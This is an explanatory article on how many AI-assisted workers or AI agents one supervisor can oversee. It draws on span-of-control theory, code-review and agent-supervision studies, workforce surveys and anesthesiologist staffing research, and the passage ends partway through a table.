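# Supervisor workload and the number of AI-assisted workers one person can oversee

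## What a supervisor of AI-assisted workers has to check

Many people now use an AI system to draft part of their work, such as a police report, a block of code, or a letter to a claimant. A supervisor usually has to check the result, approve it, or take the blame for it later. The supervision ratio is the number of workers one supervisor covers. It can differ from the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. For example, a senior engineer may review code from colleagues who report to someone else.

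Workers who draft faster also submit more, but their supervisor has no more time to check it. Whether a rule that puts a person in charge of checking achieves much depends on how many of the mistakes that person still finds when covering ten workers, or thirty.

### From draft to sign-off

In the usual arrangement, an AI system drafts each item and a worker accepts or edits it. The supervisor then approves each item, checks a sample, or reviews only the items flagged as unusual.

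For example, Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes the narrative part of a police report from body-camera audio. After the officer stops recording, the software transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer enters the incident type and charge level, and picks a length. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer then fills in the bracketed gaps where the audio lacked a fact, corrects the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail, and submits the report for supervisor review.

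Departments can switch on further safeguards. The software can block submission until the officer deletes absurd sentences planted in the draft, such as one in which the members of a spy network turn out to be squirrels. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet that threshold without correcting anything.

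All of these controls apply to the officer. The supervisor, who usually was not at the scene, gets a finished narrative and has to judge whether it is accurate and complete, and whether the officer really read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reviewed police records and Axon's manuals and concluded that readers often cannot tell which parts of a report the AI wrote, because Draft One discarded its original draft when the officer closed the window (EFF, 2025). Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original, but departments have to turn it on.

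### Approving everything, sampling, and exceptions

An arrangement in which a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect is commonly called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes a consequential action, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections help train the system.

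Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that the checking works. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, sets two tests that a signature alone does not meet. Oversight is "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm.

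Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. In a supervised team, the bias can affect both people, since the worker may trust the draft and the supervisor may trust that the worker checked it.

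How much a supervisor has to read depends first on the review policy. A supervisor who must approve every item has a chance to catch every error, but the workload grows with each item submitted.

A supervisor who samples reads a share of the items and lets the rest through. Random sampling is useful for estimating how often a worker's output is wrong, but it is a poor way to stop individual errors. Someone who reads a quarter of the items and spots 80% of the flaws in them catches only 20% of all the flaws. Sampling AI-drafted work also requires a list of that work. In 2025, the police department of Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce a list of its reports written with Draft One, Axon's AI drafting tool. Axon now describes usage reports that cover a whole department.

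A supervisor who reviews only exceptions lets routine items through and checks the doubtful ones. The workload then depends on how well something other than the supervisor picks out likely mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in clinical audits, in which an AI agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys failed after a scan. Some answers go straight through and others go to a clinician. Two of the 16 systems tested had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits, which could not be predicted from the accuracy scores. The calculation assumes a model of the human reviewer, so it estimates the amount of review needed but not its quality.

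### Why headcount does not measure load

Load is the number of items to check multiplied by the time each one needs. If *N* workers each submit *k* items a day and a proper check takes *t* minutes, then

load = *N* × *k* × *t* minutes a day.

Utilization is the share of the supervisor's review time that incoming work takes up, calculated by dividing the load by the minutes available for review. Headcount, *N*, is only one factor in that load.

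In a hypothetical example, a supervisor has 360 minutes a day for review, each worker submits 12 items a day, and 5% of the items are flawed.

| Workers | Items a day | Flawed items a day | Minutes available per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 120 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 240 | 12 | 1.5 |

Suppose the team stays at five, but each worker gets an AI tool that doubles output to 24 items. The supervisor now has 120 items to check and 3 minutes for each, the same as if the team had grown to ten, even though the organization chart hasn't changed. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, the supervisor's utilization rises from 83% to 167%, and the supervisor must either let a queue build up or check less carefully.

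Each item can also take longer to check. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 about reviewing colleagues' code. Sixty percent of those who answered the question said they saw oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said less often. More respondents reported an increase than a decrease in code that was subtly wrong (40% to 26%) and in authors who could not explain their own changes (49% to 26%). These figures are perceptions from the 9% of invited developers who replied, and the reviewers were mostly colleagues, not managers. The interviews also revealed extra work that a count of workers would miss. Reviewers used to go easier on authors with a good record, but one now gives every change the same scrutiny, "as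 if an intern has written the code", because an author's record no longer indicates how much care went into the change.

Giving reviewers an AI tool too does not clearly help them keep up. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up, although most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines open-source projects that adopted GitHub's automated code reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, but submissions rose sharply at first and maintainers' total review workload increased. The number of bot contributions stayed high afterwards, and they took longer to review and merge.

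The work of checking also tends to fall on particular people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, core contributors to open-source projects reviewed about 6% more code submissions and made about 30% fewer code commits of their own, relative to other contributors. (The paper prints 42.9% for the fall in commits because of a dropped minus sign.) Some of the extra checking is never logged. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 employees. Product managers and designers there began to write code with AI, so more people were producing code that needed checking even though the company had hired no one. Engineers then spent more time correcting and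 coaching them, often in chat threads or at somebody's desk.

A lower error rate helps a supervisor less when output also rises. Suppose AI doubles output and halves the error rate, from 5% to 2.5%. The number of flawed items stays the same, but they are spread among twice as many items. At 3 minutes an item, the supervisor reads for an average of two hours per flawed item instead of one.

Errors also vary widely in how hard they are to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, the code totaled a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed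 the planted defect in 28 of 71 cases, with rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 35 did their targeted checks produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The participants were in the position of workers, not supervisors, so their ratings suggest that a supervisor learns little by asking workers how confident they are.

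### What to count

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the supervisor detects. It can fall even when the number of errors caught rises. For example, a supervisor might catch 8 of 10 flawed items. If the team grows and the number of flawed items doubles to 20, the supervisor, now hurried, might catch 10. A manager who counts corrections would see an improvement from 8 to 10, but the catch rate would have dropped from 80% to 50%. Escaped errors, the flawed items that pass review and matter most to the claimant or patient, would have risen from 2 to 10.

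A false alarm is a sound item that the supervisor sends back. The worker loses time, and the supervisor has to check the item again. A supervisor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also sends back every sound item. Delay is the time an item waits for a decision. A supervisor under pressure can protect the catch rate by letting the queue grow, or clear the queue by skimming, so a catch rate reported without the delay can hide that a team is falling behind. The pressure to skim often comes from the workers. One developer told Newman and colleagues, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

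### Oversight beyond reading the output

Reading finished items is only part of the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Much of the work came before the agent produced anything. Developers wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete, which the paper calls a priori control. They also planned with the agent, debating the design and splitting the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the hardest lines of code themselves and let the agent fill in the rest.

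Participants rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked closely at its reasoning, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. They discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, and how closely they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

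The developers found agent-written code slow to review because they had not written it. After the agent fixed a fault, they felt obliged to review the whole change again in case the agent had altered something else. The supervisor's workload therefore depends on the number of reviews, which can exceed the number of items. If a fifth of the items in the ten-worker illustration needed a second review, the supervisor would have 144 reviews instead of 120, with 2.5 minutes for each.

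To cope, the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, skimmed summaries, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. On unfamiliar ground they tended to trust the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect had passed its tests. The interviews are a limited guide to supervision because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, all were regular users of agents, and they were checking agents that they ran themselves. A supervisor of people is further removed from the agent's work. Some of the preparatory work does carry over. For example, a police department that bars Draft One from felony reports exercises a priori control over all its officers with one setting, whereas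 review time grows with every report.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe earlier research on human oversight as largely conceptual, or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The evidence on how many workers one person can supervise is even thinner. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers how their work had changed, and Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant a single agent. Neither team varied the number of workers per supervisor and counted the errors supervisors missed. Few researchers in any field have done this, so most conclusions about the ratio rest on indirect evidence, such as how error detection changes with the time spent on each item and how well attention lasts over hours of checking.

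## How many people or AI agents one person can supervise

The best-known early attempt to find the right team size is a 1933 paper by V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, which Gulick and Urwick (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas counted the relationships that a superior has to keep in mind and concluded that one person should supervise at most five others, and most probably only four.

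### Graicunas's count of relationships

Graicunas counted six relationships for a supervisor with two subordinates. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone, which gives two relationships. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted twice because each man behaves differently when the other is there. The last two are Dick's opinion of Harry and Harry's opinion of Dick, which Tom has to remember when they work together.

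With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) between colleagues. Each subordinate can also meet the boss alongside any selection of the other *n* − 1, which adds *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. The total is

*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

Graicunas also published a lower count, in which each group and each pair of colleagues appears only once.

| Subordinates | Relationships, highest count | Relationships, lowest count |
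|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 12 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

Neither column measures how many relationships a person can handle, so Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between colleagues and 28 group relationships. His table gives those same numbers for four subordinates, so he assumed the limit of four rather than deriving it. He cited as support military practice and the "span of attention", the six or so digits that most people can repeat after hearing them once. But recalling digits and supervising people are different tasks, as Nelson (1966) noted in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*.

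Graicunas made an exception for routine work, in which each person has a separate task and little contact with colleagues. He also thought senior managers could supervise more people if their subordinates' work did not overlap. A British general commanding an infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

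A supervisor who checks letters from 12 separate caseworkers is close to that exception. Each additional caseworker adds about the same number of letters, so the load grows linearly. Graicunas's curve may fit better where a dozen developers and their AI agents all edit the same program, since one person's change can break another's.

Nelson argued that the formula can overstate the load because many of the possible relationships hardly matter in practice. In a life insurance company, the actuary may talk to the controller every day but seldom to the head of the sales agency, though all three report to the same executive. The load depends on how often the boss has to step in and how much attention each occasion takes. Training, clear plans and delegated authority reduce both. A foreman on a production line with fixed procedures can therefore supervise more people than one in a workshop where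 every job is different. Nelson argued from management theory and examples, and did not test how much any of these factors widens the span of control.

Later writers mostly gave up on a single number. *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, a research summary from IZA World of Labor, concludes that company structures vary too much for a universal rule. More knowledgeable workers need less of a manager's time, which allows larger teams, but each worker in a larger team gets less attention, and the quality of decisions may suffer. *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization*, which draws on the consulting firm McKinsey's work with clients, similarly concludes that chasing one number can make an organization less effective.

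### Supervision by exception

Economists have a more useful starting point, the time each worker takes from the supervisor. In a model Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers deal with the problems they can solve and refer the rest to someone more knowledgeable, the "solver". *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) uses a later version of the model, from which we can derive the span, or the number of workers one solver can support.

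Suppose each worker takes on one problem in a given period and refers a share *q* of problems. Each referral takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time in that period. One worker then uses *hq* of the solver's time on average, and *n* workers use *nhq*. The solver is fully occupied when *nhq* = 1, so

*n* = 1/(*hq*).

Halving the share of referred problems doubles the span, and so does halving the time that each one takes.

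In the hypothetical example, checking all 12 of a worker's daily items at 6 minutes each takes 72 of the supervisor's 360 minutes, so the supervisor can cover 5 workers. If workers instead refer 10% of their items and the supervisor spends 15 minutes on each referral, each worker takes up an average of 18 minutes a day and the supervisor can cover 20. A worker with the same 360-minute day spends 30 minutes on each item, so in the formula *h* is 0.5, *q* is 0.1 and *n* is 20. Supervising 20 workers would leave no slack, so referrals that arrived close together would have to wait.

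A fourfold increase in the span, with more time for each doubtful item, depends on workers recognizing the items they get wrong. In the model they always do, because a worker who cannot solve a problem produces nothing. A caseworker with an AI drafting tool gets a finished-looking letter whether or not they can solve the problem, so they may not notice when it is wrong.

Twenty workers handle 240 items a day and refer 24 of them to the supervisor. At a 5% error rate, 12 of the 240 items are flawed, and the number of those that reach the supervisor depends on which items the workers refer.

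| Arrangement | Flawed items a day | Reach the supervisor | Never reach the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 workers, every item checked | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 workers, who refer every flawed item | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 workers, who refer half of the flawed items | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 workers, whose referrals have nothing to do with the flaws | 12 | 1.2 | 10.8 |

The supervisor's workload is the same in all three arrangements with 20 workers. The catch rate cannot be higher than the share of flawed items that workers refer. If workers refer half of the flawed items and the supervisor catches 90% of those, the overall catch rate is 45%. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a planted defect were confident in their work, so workers may refer fewer than half of the flawed items for some tasks.

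A fall in referrals can also mislead managers who use the formula to set team sizes. Suppose a company introduces an AI tool and referrals fall from 10% to 5%, so the supervisor now has time for 40 workers. Referrals may have fallen because the tool solves problems that the workers couldn't, or because its fluent drafts stop them from noticing those problems. The supervisor's workload is the same in both cases, so someone has to check a sample of the items that were not referred to find out which happened.

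### Robots, fan-out and waiting time

Robotics researchers arrived at nearly the same formula. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Each robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

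fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

A robot that needs 3 minutes of attention and then runs for 9 minutes unattended takes a quarter of the operator's time, so one person could run four. The share of the operator's time that each robot takes corresponds to *hq* in Garicano's model.

The calculation assumes that the operator turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this by adding waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

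fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If the robot in the example waits an average of 1.5 minutes each time, fan-out falls from four to three. A vehicle may wait while the operator finishes with another vehicle or works out what the waiting one was doing. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention, which Cummings and Mitchell attributed to a loss of situation awareness.

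That last cause produced most of the delay in their simulations of unmanned aircraft. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. The reduction was 36% even with highly automated aircraft, which called on the operator only for exceptions. A supervisor who relies on referrals faces a greater risk than the operator in this model, because a flawed letter goes out if nobody refers it, whereas the operator may eventually notice a drone that has waited too long.

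These are predictions from a model, but Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) also varied the number of vehicles in an experiment. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Performance also tended to drop once they were busy more than about 70% of the time, well below the 100% that the simple span formula allows.

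These results come from measured performance and show that a person can be overloaded even when machines do most of the work. But the figure of 16 does not apply to office work, because a missile flies itself between instructions and its operator doesn't have to check written work for false statements.

### What economic models predict about AI

In Garicano's formula, AI can change the span by changing either *q* or *h*. Ide and Talamàs focus on *q*. They add AI to the model as an algorithm that has a fixed level of knowledge and can replace a person as a worker or a solver. The effect on spans depends on that level of knowledge.

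If AI has about as much knowledge as people who were workers before it arrived, some of those workers become problem solvers. The most knowledgeable solvers switch from helping the best human workers to supervising AI, which has less knowledge than those workers and refers more problems, so these solvers' spans shrink. In the hypothetical example, a supervisor who switched from workers referring 5% of items to AI agents referring 10% could cover 20 agents instead of 40 workers. The spans of the least knowledgeable original solvers grow, because they now help average workers instead of the weakest.

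If AI knows as much as the earlier solvers, everyone who remains a solver has a larger span. The model also allows very large firms in which one human solver supervises production by AI. The common expectation that AI widens spans holds for everyone only in this second case.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, holds workers' knowledge fixed and changes the cost of coordinating them. Each worker takes up a share *c* of the manager's capacity, so the maximum span is 1/*c*. AI lowers that cost according to

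*c* = *c*₀/(1 + γ*K*),

where *c*₀ is the cost without AI, *K* is the amount of coordinating AI that the firm uses and γ is how effective it is. In Farach's example, a newsroom editor has a starting cost of 0.3 and can coordinate about 3.3 reporters. With *K* = 5 and γ = 1, the cost falls to 0.05 and the editor can coordinate 20. The editor-in-chief can then run the whole reporting staff directly, and the newsroom no longer needs section editors.

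Farach suggests that the same equations apply to one worker directing several AI agents, since each agent needs instructions and monitoring. But the wider span follows almost directly from the assumption that AI lowers coordination costs, and the example doesn't link *K* = 5 to any real tool. The production equations also count flawed work the same as sound work, even though an editor who could coordinate 20 reporters might not have time to read what they wrote.

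Farach cites Ewens and Giroud (2025), who found in a sample of more than 3,100 US public companies that firms cut management layers after adopting AI. This supports the prediction about company structure, although a company can cut a layer even if the remaining managers can't check the work. However, Farach also cites a 2025 model of knowledge hierarchies by Xu and co-authors in which generative AI narrows spans because it erodes workers' skills. Less skilled workers would have a higher *q* in the referral formula.

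### Supervising several coding agents

The closest recent experiment concerns people who supervise AI agents rather than AI-assisted workers. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied developers who run several coding agents at once, each in its own session.

They first interviewed 14 developers at their own research organization who regularly ran several sessions at once. Eight of the 14 typically ran three, and most of the group ran between two and four. The most sessions each developer had handled on their own computer ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first to finish.

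All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Eleven divided up the code or tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work, a practical way to remove the cross-relationships that Graicunas counted. They still lost track of what they had told each agent. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, and some returned to a session to find it stuck. Cummings and Mitchell described the same kind of waiting time in a different setting.

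Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps developers plan which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen other developers each worked for 20 minutes on one small software project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. Each project had six tickets, or assigned tasks. The researchers varied the order and which project developers did with the tool.

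| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents the developer would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The first three rows come from observation and logs, and the last is the developers' own estimate. Tickets completed per minute rose by 63%. So a better display let people run about one more agent and finish more work, at least in short tasks with clear requirements.

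It is less clear that the developers supervised the work any better. Nobody in the experiment had to review code, manage submissions or merge changes, which is much of what a supervisor would do. Developers' sense of control and of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly. Fifteen of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at working this way. The experiment therefore measured fan-out, the number of agents a person can keep busy, when the interaction time includes very little checking.

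Counting the time needed to check agents' work could greatly reduce the number one person can supervise. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a developer who read every line would fall behind even one agent that wrote continuously, because each minute of its output would take at least three and a half minutes to read. People who run three or more agents therefore rely on pauses in the agents' work, or on tests and summaries, or leave some of the code unread.

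### The "brain fry" survey

A Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies has helped to popularize the idea that three is a natural limit. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues reported the survey in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. "Brain fry" is their name for mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI tools too much.

The survey asked workers how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that AI tools had increased their overall productivity. According to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, average agreement was 3.3 among people who used one tool at a time, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, says productivity "plummeted" at four tools. That is too strong for a 0.4-point drop in average agreement, and people using four or more tools still reported a larger benefit than people using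 one.

The survey counted tools, not agents or workers, and did not measure output. Someone might use four tools for four unrelated chores, or one tool to run ten agents. People with four tools may also have already had busier or more fragmented jobs. The result is a reason to test whether supervision gets harder beyond three parallel streams of AI work, but it doesn't establish how many agents or workers one person can supervise.

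Rogelberg writes that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Some said they made more small mistakes when they had brain fry. These are also self-reports, but they fit the ParallelPilot interviews, in which one developer said that running several sessions left the brain "fried quickly".

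### Team sizes in 2025 and 2026

Companies have been widening spans without waiting for evidence about errors. The polling firm Gallup found that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, as Harter reports in *Span of Control*. The increase since Gallup's first measurement in 2013 is nearly 50%. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, writes that the number has "nearly doubled", which does not match Gallup's own account.)

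The average overstates the size of the typical team. The median has stayed at about five or six, and two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten reports. Much of the recent rise comes from very large teams, and 13% of managers now have 25 or more direct reports. If each person submitted 12 items a day, as in the hypothetical example, a manager with 25 reports would have 72 seconds for each item, and one with 12 reports would have two and a half minutes.

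Most managers could not spend 360 minutes a day on checking. In Gallup's data, 97% of managers also do work of their own, and the median manager spends 40% of working time on it. That leaves 288 minutes of an eight-hour day for everything else. A supervisor who spent all of that time on review, at 6 minutes per item, could cover four workers instead of five.

Gallup's research suggests that large teams can work well. Employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged regardless of team size, and managers with more talent for the job coped better with large teams. Gallup sells tools for selecting and training managers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. More importantly for supervision, engagement measures how workers feel about their jobs, and an engaged team can still send out letters with mistakes.

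Lichtenberg cites a 2024 prediction by the research firm Gartner that one in five businesses would use AI to streamline management layers, and a Gartner survey in which 75% of human-resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed. A more recent survey also suggests that demands on managers are growing. Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, published the survey of 521 human-resources and business leaders in the US and UK in October 2026. Forty-seven percent said managers led larger teams than three years earlier, and 78% said their managers oversaw people who used AI tools, agents or both, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure*. The Betterworks results are leaders' impressions, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

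Meta went far beyond the average. In April 2026, Lichtenberg reported that its new applied AI engineering division had 50 employees for each manager, about twice what people had once considered the outer limit. A manager who spent six hours a day checking 12 items from each of 50 workers would have 36 seconds per item. The manager therefore could not have done much of the checking, but Meta's engineers presumably review one another's code, so the ratio doesn't show how much checking the work received.

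Meta has since partly reversed course. In August, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents delivered less than expected. In September, Business Insider reported that Meta was asking some non-managers in its applied AI division whether they wanted to lead teams again. Some of the roughly 7,000 employees moved into the division had previously been managers, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). The offer was reportedly voluntary, and Tronco gives no new ratio. She links the change to the difficulty of coordinating people while developing AI quickly, which is closer to Graicunas's concern than to the number of errors that got through.

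## What happened when one clinician supervised more staff

Company surveys count how many people report to each manager, but not how many mistakes the manager misses. Hospitals come closer to recording both, because one senior clinician is often responsible for the work of several people at once. In American operating rooms, a nurse anesthetist or trainee doctor usually stays with the patient throughout the operation, while an anesthesiologist, the specialist doctor in charge, may direct the anesthesia in several rooms at the same time.

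Like a supervisor of AI-assisted workers, an anesthesiologist is accountable for work that other people do and divides limited time among them, covering more people on some days than on others. But an anesthesiologist oversees a live procedure, in which a problem may leave only minutes to act, whereas a letter to a claimant can wait in a queue. The nurse also watches the patient continuously and can handle many problems alone. The staff in these studies were not passing on drafts from an AI system, so the results offer little evidence about errors that a worker never notices. Most of the studies also count harm to patients rather than missed errors, so they don't give a catch rate.

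### Anesthesiologists covering one to four operations

The largest study of the ratio is by Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*. They analyzed 578,815 patients from an initial set of 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

The number of operations an anesthesiologist covers can change during a patient's surgery, so Burns and colleagues used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate a time-weighted average for each patient. If the anesthesiologist covered two operations for the first hour and four for the next two hours, the average would be 3.3.

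Hospitals do not assign these workloads at random. A manager may give an anesthesiologist four rooms only when the patients are healthy and the operations simple, which would make the higher ratio look safer than it is. Burns and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each operation was to fall into each workload group, given the patient, the procedure and the hospital. They matched operations on these estimates, called propensity scores, to compare operations that looked alike in the records apart from the ratio.

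The researchers then counted patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication, such as a heart or breathing problem, bleeding or an infection. The baseline group was patients whose anesthesiologist covered an average of more than one and up to two operations at a time.

| Average operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Extra cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
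| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Baseline |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.9 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 6.9 |

A further 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered only their operation.

Death or a complication was 14% more common in the highest group than in the baseline group, but the absolute increase was 0.69 percentage points. If the higher ratio caused the whole difference, it would harm about one extra patient in every 145 in the highest group and about one in every 530 in the middle group. Both differences were statistically significant. The odds were 1.15 times the baseline in the highest group (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21) and 1.04 times in the middle group (1.01 to 1.08).

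Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. The remaining bias could make covering more rooms look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Managers may know that a patient is fragile in ways the records don't show, and keep that patient away from a busy anesthesiologist. But an anesthesiologist may also cover four rooms because the whole hospital is short of staff that day, and a shortage of ward nurses could then explain some of the complications. The outcome also includes infections and other problems that an anesthesiologist may have had little chance to prevent.

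In Michigan Medicine's *Surgery risks go up depending upon anesthesiologists workload*, Burns noted that the results apply only to teams in which one anesthesiologist directs up to four overlapping operations, and co-author Sachin Kheterpal called for more research to replicate the results. Kheterpal also said that addressing the differences in care could reduce adverse events for "hundreds of thousands of patients". At the study's rates, that would take a very long time, because even if every patient were in the highest group, it would take more than 14 million operations to produce 100,000 extra cases.

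The data cannot show why patients did worse. A busy anesthesiologist might know less about each patient or be in another room at a critical moment.

### When two people need the supervisor at once

A supervisor can have plenty of time on average and still be unavailable when someone needs help. Suppose each of *n* workers needs the supervisor for a share *p* of the time, and their needs arise independently. The chance that at least two of them need the supervisor at a given moment is 1 minus the chance that nobody does and the chance that exactly one does:

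1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Workers | Chance of a clash if each needs help 10% of the time | Chance of a clash if each needs help 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |

In the 10% column, the average demand on the supervisor rises in proportion to the number of workers, but the chance of a clash rises faster. Going from two workers to ten multiplies the demand by five and the chance of a clash by 26, because a clash requires a pair of workers, and ten workers can form 45 pairs while two can form only one.

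The 50% column shows what happens when many people need help during the same part of the day. A supervisor with three workers might rarely have clashes in the afternoon but have them half the time at 8 a.m., if all three start a difficult task then.

Supervisors can reduce clashes by covering for one another. If *p* is 10% and two supervisors each look after their own two workers, there is about a 2% chance that at least one supervisor faces a clash. If they share all four workers, someone has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which has about a 0.4% chance of happening.

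Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, measured these clashes using a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They first marked the "critical portions" of each case, when the anesthesiologist should be in the room. These included putting the patient under, removing the breathing tube, turning the patient over, and some emergencies, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes.

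For each day, Epstein and Dexter then found the largest number of rooms in a critical portion at once for at least five minutes, and checked whether a given number of anesthesiologists could have covered them. With all 24 rooms in use, one anesthesiologist for every two rooms means 12 anesthesiologists, and one for every three means eight. If nine rooms needed an anesthesiologist at once, a team of 12 could cover them but a team of eight could not, which they called a supervision lapse.

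| Rooms per anesthesiologist | Days with at least one lapse | Leaving out critical portions up to 8 a.m. | Leaving those out but counting staff breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

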